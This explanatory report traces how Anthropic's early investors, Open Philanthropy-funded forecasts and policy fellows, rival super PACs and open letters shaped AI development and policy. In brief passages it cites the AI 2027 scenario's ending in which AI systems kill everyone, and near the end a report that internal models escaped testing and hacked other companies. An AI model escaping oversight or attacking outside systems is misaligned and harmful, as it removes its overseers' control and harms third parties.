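In March 2023, Tallinn's Future of Life Institute publicly called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anthropic didn't sign, and Clark said that it doesn't sign petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round, told Semafor he was disappointed. He said his plan to "displace money that doesn't care" had failed. By 2026 he felt that each individual stakeholder had less and less of a voice at Anthropic.

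There is also little sign that backers changed what Anthropic studied. In its first announcement, Anthropic said it planned to make large models more reliable, interpretable and responsive to human feedback. Olah had been working on interpretability for years, and Amodei had worked on learning from human preferences at OpenAI. Tallinn and Moskovitz seem to have funded an agenda the founders already had.

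They may have had more effect on the timing. Tallinn believes the founders could have raised the same sum from venture investors, perhaps at a better valuation, but didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He thinks "aligned" investors may also have helped with recruitment, though he isn't sure. One reason for caution is that his account reduces his responsibility for speeding up AI, though it also reduces his credit for Anthropic's safety work.

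If he is right, investors willing to wait for returns may have made it easier for Anthropic to keep Claude unreleased in 2022. At the third round, by contrast, Anthropic said it hoped to expand its products, and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, which led the round, joined the board. But ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and it would have pushed almost any developer towards selling products, whoever its shareholders were.

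One member of the circle, Wei Dai, declined a chance to invest. Dai, a computer scientist whose writing on decision theory is well known in the safety community, didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn had similar worries and discussed them at the time with Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, but invested anyway. He says it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused.

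Amodei has acknowledged that investors can gain influence without voting rights. In a 2025 message to staff about raising funds from Gulf states, he wrote that the implied promise of future investment gives investors "some soft power". He proposed accepting the money Anthropic could get without conditions and resisting if investors asked for more. The same reasoning applies to Amazon and Google, on which Anthropic depends for computing power as well as capital.

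Bankman-Fried's stake had the least influence for its size. Tallinn says FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares, which would be 86% of the second round. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Anthropic had lost its largest early backer, but its research continued in much the same direction. This continuity is weak evidence that his views had mattered little, because his shares never carried a vote and Google was investing within months.

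FTX's bankruptcy estate owned about 8% of Anthropic and sold it to institutional buyers in 2024. Augment gives the price as $884 million, but that appears to cover only the first sale, of about two-thirds of the shares. The estate sold the rest for roughly $450 million. Anthropic had sold the stake to a fellow believer in AI risk, but the estate sold it to whoever would buy it, and used the proceeds to help repay FTX's creditors.

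## Forecasts that moved grants, policy and investment

Anthropic's first backers were betting on how quickly AI would advance as well as on the company, and people in or near their circle wrote some of the best-known forecasts of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drafted one in 2020 to help the funder decide how urgent AI was. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published an essay called "Situational Awareness" and then raised a hedge fund. A group led by another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, released the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. All three forecasts extrapolate from the growth of computing power and found influential readers, but there is much less evidence that those readers then did anything differently.

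### How the Cotra report works

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and Open Philanthropy was already making grants on that basis when Cotra set out to check his estimate with a careful model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her report estimates when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have this effect if enough people used copies of it.

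The calculation starts with an estimate by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. He assumed that each synapse fires about once a second and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten operations. Cotra guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as many operations a second, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's.

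She then had to estimate how many operations training such a model would take. That depends partly on how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well, which she called the effective horizon length. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that plays the strategy game StarCraft may wait ten minutes. Nobody knew which comparison with biology was right, so Cotra used six "anchors" and gave each a weight. The figures below are from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the report.

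| Anchor | Assumption | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does by the age of 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network; feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes; feedback takes years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network; feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
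| Long horizon | Brain-like network; feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six anchors are much too low.

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford the required computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected the most anyone would spend on training a model to double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's annual output. For each year, she compared the computation a developer could afford with the range of amounts that might be needed. The probability that the affordable amount would be enough reached 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and about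 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

The weights were subjective, and Cotra tested the effect of making them equal. The median hardly moved, but the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years changed a good deal. This was a problem for Open Philanthropy, which cared most about the possibility of an early arrival.

The median now looks far too late, mostly because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, says that algorithms became about three times as efficient every year, whereas Cotra had expected gains of about 30%. Including hardware and spending, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020. Reaching the medium-horizon anchor from that level would take about 21 years at the slower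 rate and 11 at the faster one.

Cotra had warned in the report that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on one paper about image recognition and on Paul Christiano's summary of an older study, which she chose not to examine in detail. Christiano was her fiancé by 2022, when Astral Codex Ten published its review, *Biological Anchors*, and they have since married. The error was mostly not his, because his summary was close to the study's result and Cotra then lowered the rate on her own judgement.

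### From a shared draft to grants

Cotra recalls in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that she wrote the report between about May 2019 and July 2020. Her colleague David Roodman, an economist, reviewed a draft in April 2020, months before its release (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). In September, Cotra shared the report on LessWrong as a folder of documents. In the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked readers not to post the report's main graphs on Facebook or Twitter because its conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

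Cotra told AXRP that she had left her report as a draft partly because she was sick of working on it. People she respected also worried that a polished version would spread on Twitter and encourage more investment in making AI more capable, though she wasn't fully convinced of this danger.

The report became well known anyway. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. Alexander predicted in a 2022 review that the report would affect millions of dollars in funding. Epoch AI had heard that people were already using the report's results in work on AI governance.

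According to Cotra, Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether there was a good case that transformative AI had a "tens of percent" chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, the funder would spend more on AI relative to other risks and make more specific bets on today's companies and methods. If Cotra had found no plausible route to it within 30 years, the funder would have moved towards slower work, such as reaching high-school students, and talked much less about AI.

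Cotra did find a plausible route, but Open Philanthropy had already been acting on the assumption that one existed, so the report seems to have mostly confirmed an existing decision. It may have made the funder more confident and helped it persuade others, but Cotra didn't name a large grant that depended on the result. She did mention a small project that began afterwards, in which a grantee collected data on algorithmic progress, a sensible choice given what went wrong with the forecast.

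Cotra has since moved her own dates much earlier. In 2022 she brought her median forward from 2050 to 2040. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research that year. About a month later, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, described her forecasts for software engineering as much too conservative. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. By November 2026 she was saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

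### "Situational Awareness" and the fund

Cotra's colleagues had worried that a forecast might attract investment, and Aschenbrenner deliberately used his to attract it. He had worked for the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grantmaking organisation, and then on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control systems more capable than people. In his essay, he thanks Karnofsky, Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Carl Shulman, among others, for discussions that shaped his thinking.

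Aschenbrenner opens by saying that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, can see what is coming. This flatters readers by implying that they will soon join the group, and it makes outsiders' disagreement look like ignorance. But the argument that follows uses trends that anyone can check.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" measures AI progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computation used in training had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms were adding another half. Together, these amount to a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. Aschenbrenner adds gains from "unhobbling", such as letting a chatbot use tools and work on long tasks. He compares GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a bright high-school student. He predicts that another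 jump of that size would produce models able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027, and that hundreds of millions of copies of them could then greatly speed up AI research.

The growth rate was a good estimate, since it almost matches the 10.7-fold figure in Alexander's retrospective. The inference from that growth to an automated researcher is weaker, because it relies on a comparison with schoolchildren. Cotra had tried to avoid this kind of extrapolation from how impressive AI seems to people.

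Aschenbrenner also expected the US government to take over the leading AI projects, and warned against building the most important data centres in Gulf dictatorships. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checks the essay against events, notes that despite this warning, Washington authorised the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to firms in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

Investors responded more readily. The fund, also called Situational Awareness, counted among its anchor investors Patrick and John Collison, who founded Stripe, where Greg Brockman used to work, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Its main US vehicle made its first sale to investors on 1 November 2024, according to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), which draws on regulatory filings. Shulman, whom Aschenbrenner thanks in the essay, became his partner after working at a fund linked to Peter Thiel,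 as Residual Research's *The Fund That Read Its Own Essay* reports.

The fund began with about $225 million and gained 193% in 2025, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, an article on a German investment site. Its quarterly filings list shares and options traded in the United States but leave out private companies and short sales, and they count an option at the value of the underlying shares. Their totals are therefore not the size of the fund. The figures for March 2026 are from *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), those for June from Equibles' *Situational Awareness LP*, and those for September from Singh's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*.

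| Holdings at the end of | Reported value | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $5.5 billion | Nearly 30 holdings |
| March 2026 | $13.7 billion | Includes $8.5 billion of options that gain if chip companies' shares fall |
| June 2026 | $20.3 billion | 24 positions, the largest making up 28% |
| September 2026 | $1.6 billion | Nine positions, including $441 million in the Australian cloud company SharonAI |

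The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, and its assets peaked at about $45 billion, including borrowed money. In July, AI stocks fell sharply. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* reports that Aschenbrenner's holdings in two Asian memory-chip makers, SK Hynix and Kioxia, lost 55–65%, while some software companies he had bet against rose as much as 50%. He had to sell about $16 billion of shares in one block, reportedly to the hedge fund Citadel, leaving him with around $10 billion, mostly in private companies.

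The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year, because £100 invested at the start of the year had grown to £539 before shrinking to about £189, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*. Someone who invested at the end of June had no earlier gains to offset the loss. By mid-November, every position in the September filing had fallen again, according to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24*, although the fund may have sold some of them first.

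These returns are weak evidence of whether the essay was right. AI kept improving during the summer when the fund nearly collapsed, and a fund can make money from a popular belief that later proves false.

Aschenbrenner's fund is still the clearest case of a forecast leading to a decision. He was in his early twenties and probably could not have raised $225 million for a first fund without the essay. But his anchor investors were already deeply involved in technology, and the essay may have done more to persuade them to back him than to change their view of AI. Investors who joined in 2026 could also consider his returns.

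### Promoting a forecast and investing on it

Aschenbrenner publishes reasons to expect more from AI, and he owns shares that rise when other people raise their expectations. His 167-page letter to investors of 24 November 2026 consisted mostly of forecasts. He predicted that Claude would automate 95% of Anthropic's research work within a year, and called Anthropic's shares "shockingly cheap".

Anthropic had listed on the stock market five days earlier. Until then it had been the fund's largest private holding, according to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*. Restrictions on selling up to 303 million Anthropic shares were due to end on 15 December. The letter went to his investors, but newspapers quoted it within two days, and Elon Musk soon discussed it in public.

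Aschenbrenner has put almost all of his own wealth into the fund, Fortune (2026) reported, citing a spokesperson. This is good evidence that he believes what he writes, and it gives him the same interests as his investors. He still has a conflict of interest, because he gains when others are persuaded, even if he is sincere. Having so much of his wealth tied to one forecast also gives him a strong reason to overlook evidence against it.

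The conflict matters most when he advises people who don't invest with him. Fortune reports that he has held private discussions with chief executives and policymakers. The essay urged the United States to build power stations and data centres quickly, and the fund has invested in power and infrastructure companies. His advice may be right, but an official hearing it in private should know what he owns at the time. The filings may not show this, because they come out up to 45 days after the end of a quarter.

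His positions don't always fit the accusation that he talks up AI for profit. In March, more than half of the reported total was in options that would pay off if chip companies' shares fell, though these may partly have been insurance for his other holdings.

Other forecasters have faced a milder version of the same problem. Cotra said in 2021 that several friends had put extra money into AI and hardware companies, and that she did no "fancy money management". One member of the *AI 2027* team worked at a venture firm that had invested early in Anthropic, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team now calls for a pause in AI development, which would probably hurt Anthropic's shares.

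### "AI 2027"

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast that held up unusually well. A year later OpenAI hired him for its policy team, where he couldn't speculate freely in public. After leaving in 2024, he founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel. His co-authors on the sequel included Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, and Scott Alexander, who made the text more readable.

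The group took comments from more than 100 people and held about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played the companies and governments in the story. Such exercises can expose gaps in a plot, but these were a weak test of the premise, because people who accept an invitation to play probably take it seriously already.

In the scenario, a leading American company automates AI research in 2027 while racing a Chinese competitor, and its AI systems build ever more capable successors. In one ending, the AI systems kill everyone by mid-2030. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control. The authors' central estimate was never quite 2027. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the start of this "intelligence explosion" had slipped to 2028, and most of the other authors expected it later.

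*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* reports that Kokotajlo has praised Cotra's model and based *AI 2027* on it, replacing her anchors with his own estimates of the computation required. *AI 2027* also used METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long it would take a human expert. It predicted that each doubling of the horizon would probably come faster than the one before.

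Under that assumption, if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within five years, whatever its starting length. With a constant doubling time, it would never become infinite. Much of the disagreement about the model is about which of these curves to use, and a few years of data can't settle that.

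In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". It wasn't clear how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. They also began to use other measures, including how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, argues that benchmarks use tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI shows that it completes much shorter tasks in messy real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected.

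The authors have repeatedly moved their dates, both later and earlier. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034. By April, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the authors moved their forecasts slightly earlier again.

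On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger change. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance.

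All the authors now think an AI that could replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They tried several methods, including:

- extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement, which gave July or September 2027;
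- extending developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, which gave mid-2028;
- keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate, which gave February 2027.

The last method relies heavily on a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong. The update also depends heavily on METR's estimate, and if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, there is much less to explain. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, Mother Jones reports, and METR's access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. The critique based on OpenAI and Google data uses little or nothing from Anthropic, so both could be right about different companies.

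*Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the update, agrees with its direction but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It also argues that many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because the companies had been describing the speed-up all along.

The people raising the alarm also aren't independent of one another. Cotra works at METR, which grew out of a nonprofit that Christiano founded. Christiano, now a director of OpenAI, said that month that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. All of them were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately.

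About a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. The best-known reader was the US vice-president, JD Vance, who told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's earlier podcast guests, evidently Kokotajlo. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, citing The Guardian, says only that Vance seemed to refer to it, and adds that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction. Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, but so far no law or executive decision is known to be based on the scenario.

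*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that the scenario's thriller plot about a race with China distracts from its warning about safety, and that only readers already committed to the cause would come away thinking mostly about safety. Vance's interview fits that criticism. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He could easily have held that view before reading the scenario, since competition with China was already a standard argument in Washington against slowing down.

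## Policy advisers, political money and joint statements

Few American officials have time to study AI forecasts, so their advisers have a lot of influence. By 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding some of these advisers and was a large donor to think tanks that employed others. Since then, people from the same circle have given money to political groups and organised open letters, sometimes on opposing sides.

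### Fellows in Congress

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for a fellowship to put people with technical expertise into government offices and think tanks. A new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, took over the programme. It trains the fellows, most of whom know about AI or biotechnology, and helps them find placements of one or two years, according to a profile in the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Under a 1970 law, a nonprofit can pay the salary of someone who works in Congress or a federal agency.

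Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that more than a dozen AI fellows held such posts. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied mainly on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of them had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the defence, homeland security and state departments and for two congressional committees that would help write any AI rules.

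Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He thought fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder wants a particular policy, or draft laws that might benefit their backers. Open Philanthropy's website said fellows would take part in "drafting legislation". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, thought paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the programme's ties. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby using a nominally independent foundation to supply Congress with foreign policy experts.

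Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the organisation had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still Open Philanthropy consultants. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the programme had no policy goals, didn't direct fellows to particular offices and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Both pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress. Zwetsloot didn't say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

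An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 complicates the claim about screening. In it, Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", but also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Applicants could easily guess which interests might help them, although this wasn't a test of belief. A programme can also end up with like-minded fellows without turning anyone away, because people who worry about AI are the most likely to apply.

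The host offices mostly played down the fellows' role. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a law that subsidises chip factories, and the committee had since hired the fellow full time. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the fellow from OpenAI was helping with the licensing plan, where a conflict would matter most. But Blumenthal had other reasons to consider licensing. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote the plan with him, and Politico didn't list Hawley as hosting a fellow. Sam Altman had also urged Congress to license AI companies.

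Supporters and critics agreed that the fellows filled a gap, because so few congressional staff understood the technology. Zwetsloot said that offices needed such people partly to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering the offices, and hoped that fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. The shortage of expertise also gives a fellow more influence, since there may be nobody else in the office who can judge the advice.

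Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, counts it as a success that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Conservatives have since taken up the criticism. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that fellows had at times worked on policies that affected effective altruists' goals. Many effective altruists, for example, support restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

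### Think tanks and licensing

The fellowship was a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending in Washington. Politico's figures for three recipients total about $115 million, less than 3% of which funded Horizon's first fellows.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million | Launching the centre |
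| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Further support |
| 2022 | Horizon fellowship | Nearly $3 million | First group of fellows |
| April 2023 | RAND Corporation | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | RAND Corporation | $10 million | Biosecurity research |

Jason Matheny connects several of these organisations. He was CSET's founding director, worked in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND, where he could spend both of the 2023 grants at his discretion. In September 2023 he also became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. RAND said it had reviewed the post for conflicts of interest and that he had no financial interest in the company.

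The best record of private lobbying is an email that Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, sent to several members of the Omidyar Network on 19 April 2023. He attached a detailed licensing proposal meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it wasn't a RAND report and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email's contents and said the document wasn't final.

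Open Philanthropy made its AI grant to RAND that same month, but the timing is poor evidence that the money produced the proposal, because a plan that had reached 40 people by 19 April was probably under way before the grant. RAND says its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. That may be true, but such rules would not stop a funder from choosing researchers who already agree with it.

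Alstott testified to a Senate panel in September, and Senator Mitt Romney said that his and other experts' testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The remark is some evidence that the testimony affected how Romney felt about AI, though he may already have been worried.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Dustin Moskovitz. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies and help start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Both arguments can be partly right. A start-up with a small model wouldn't need a licence, but one that wanted to compete with OpenAI would, and OpenAI could bear the cost more easily.

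The case that the funder wanted licensing to make money is weaker. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment into his philanthropy. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", so the company that supposedly stood to gain wasn't united behind it.

The other charge was that talk of extinction distracts Congress from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would give AI "one shot" before losing interest. RAND's spokesperson answered that analysts could discuss both kinds of risk at once. If Venkatasubramanian was right, whoever chose the first AI issue for Congress would keep it from taking up the others. Congress has adopted neither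 licensing nor broad protections against biased AI. The advisers therefore don't seem to have won what they wanted, and it isn't clear that their critics would have done better without them.

The charge about licensing has outlasted the proposal. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the investor David Sacks, whom Donald Trump had made his AI adviser in 2025, was accusing Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture". On this view, Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that only it can easily follow. The Standard reports that many people in the Trump administration also think effective altruism feeds exaggerated fears about AI. Ties to the movement once helped experts get a hearing in Washington, but officials can now treat those ties as a reason to dismiss what an expert says.

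### Rival political groups

In 2025 technology executives and investors started Leading the Future, a super PAC, to oppose AI regulation. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group's first backers included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and they planned to spend more than $100 million, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*.

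Public First Action, a nonprofit with three allied super PACs, is on the other side and supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million early in 2026. Brockman and Amodei's company were now giving to opposing groups, though Brockman had turned to Amodei, a friend, for help learning about AI in 2015.

Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its gift to influence federal elections, but neither said so publicly while the press, including Transformer, generally reported on the assumption that the money would pay for election advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction about two months later. Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that bans political contributions by government contractors.

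The misunderstanding probably helped Public First Action, because it made the group look like a serious opponent of Leading the Future. That may have attracted other donors and reassured politicians who wanted to support regulation. Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million by then, while the super PACs allied with Public First Action had spent $3.48 million and disclosed very little about where the money came from.

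The restriction may have mattered less than Transformer suggested when it concluded that Public First Action might be a "paper tiger". The group's leader, Brad Carson, had said it had raised nearly $50 million. A nonprofit of this type can't make election work its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on elections. If Carson was describing the nonprofit's own funds, it could have spent at most about $25 million on elections, and the roughly $30 million that didn't come from Anthropic would have covered that. The group wouldn't say which of its organisations had raised the money, so it isn't clear whether the figure referred to the nonprofit alone.

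Anthropic's money could also help a politician without counting as election spending. Public First Action ran an advertisement that praised Congressman Josh Gottheimer and told voters to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Because the advertisement didn't tell anyone how to vote, it didn't necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules.

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose principal donor, Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. This story embarrassed both Anthropic and a group that shares many of Coefficient Giving's concerns, so those ties are less reason to doubt it than if it had flattered Anthropic. In July Transformer also reported that Public First had hidden its support for a Colorado Democrat behind a Latino-focused PAC (*AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*).

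The groups' best-known fight was a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. Leading the Future's top target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had championed New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. Bores lost narrowly in June 2026. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same bill and wants a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future's attacks made him famous. The attacks may have helped Bores, though he could have risen in the polls anyway as voters got to know him.

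After the November midterms, the Center for AI Safety, which supports AI regulation, ran a headline in its *AI Safety Newsletter* saying that the results favoured candidates who back such regulation. Even if the centre is right, polls already showed that most Americans wanted stronger safeguards, so Public First Action does not deserve all the credit.

### The statements of 2023

The organisers of a joint statement try to turn what people say privately into a public position. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause, but *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that companies still trained models far more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced xAI that July.

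Two months after the pause letter, Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. Its signers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. *Statement on AI Risk* explained that people found it difficult to voice such concerns, and that it was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. A belief is common knowledge when everyone in a group holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know. A list of respected signers removes one reason for researchers who worry about extinction to keep quiet, which is the fear that their colleagues would laugh.

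Keeping the text to one sentence made it easier for competitors to sign together. CIO Dive reported that the more than 300 signers at launch included Altman, Demis Hassabis, Amodei and Microsoft's Kevin Scott, but nobody from Amazon. Unlike the pause letter, which Anthropic had declined to sign, the sentence didn't require any company to act.

The organisers also pointed out that Meta's leaders hadn't signed, according to Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat*. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had recently written that most AI researchers respond to such prophecies with a "face palm". His view shows that a list of signatures is limited evidence of expert opinion, since the list leaves out how many people the organisers asked and how many refused.

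Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the statement, $5.2 million in late 2022, but nothing public suggests that the funder proposed the statement or chose the signers. Neither of the 2023 texts has a public drafting record comparable to the OpenAI founders' emails, so it is impossible to tell whether company leaders influenced the wording before they signed.

### Private alarm in 2026

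In July 2026 employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* described as a call to control the pace of AI development. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, nearly half from Anthropic. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed by name, but 267 people signed anonymously, which suggests that some employees still saw a risk in taking a position their own executives had endorsed.

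In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but "express fear privately".

Two of Coxon's former colleagues supported much of this under their own names. Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade, and said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Marks said the companies keep going because of commercial incentives and because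 they believe they are racing less responsible developers.

Hubinger thought present models posed little risk, but worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI improves itself, which was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. But the Center for AI Safety had reported in August that present models from both companies had escaped internal testing and hacked other companies.

Outsiders can't tell how representative Coxon, Hubinger and Marks are of their colleagues. But Hubinger and Marks are easier to believe because they still worked at Anthropic and had something to lose by agreeing with Coxon in public. Marks's claim about seniority is also evidence against the theory that executives invent the danger for publicity while their staff know it isn't real.

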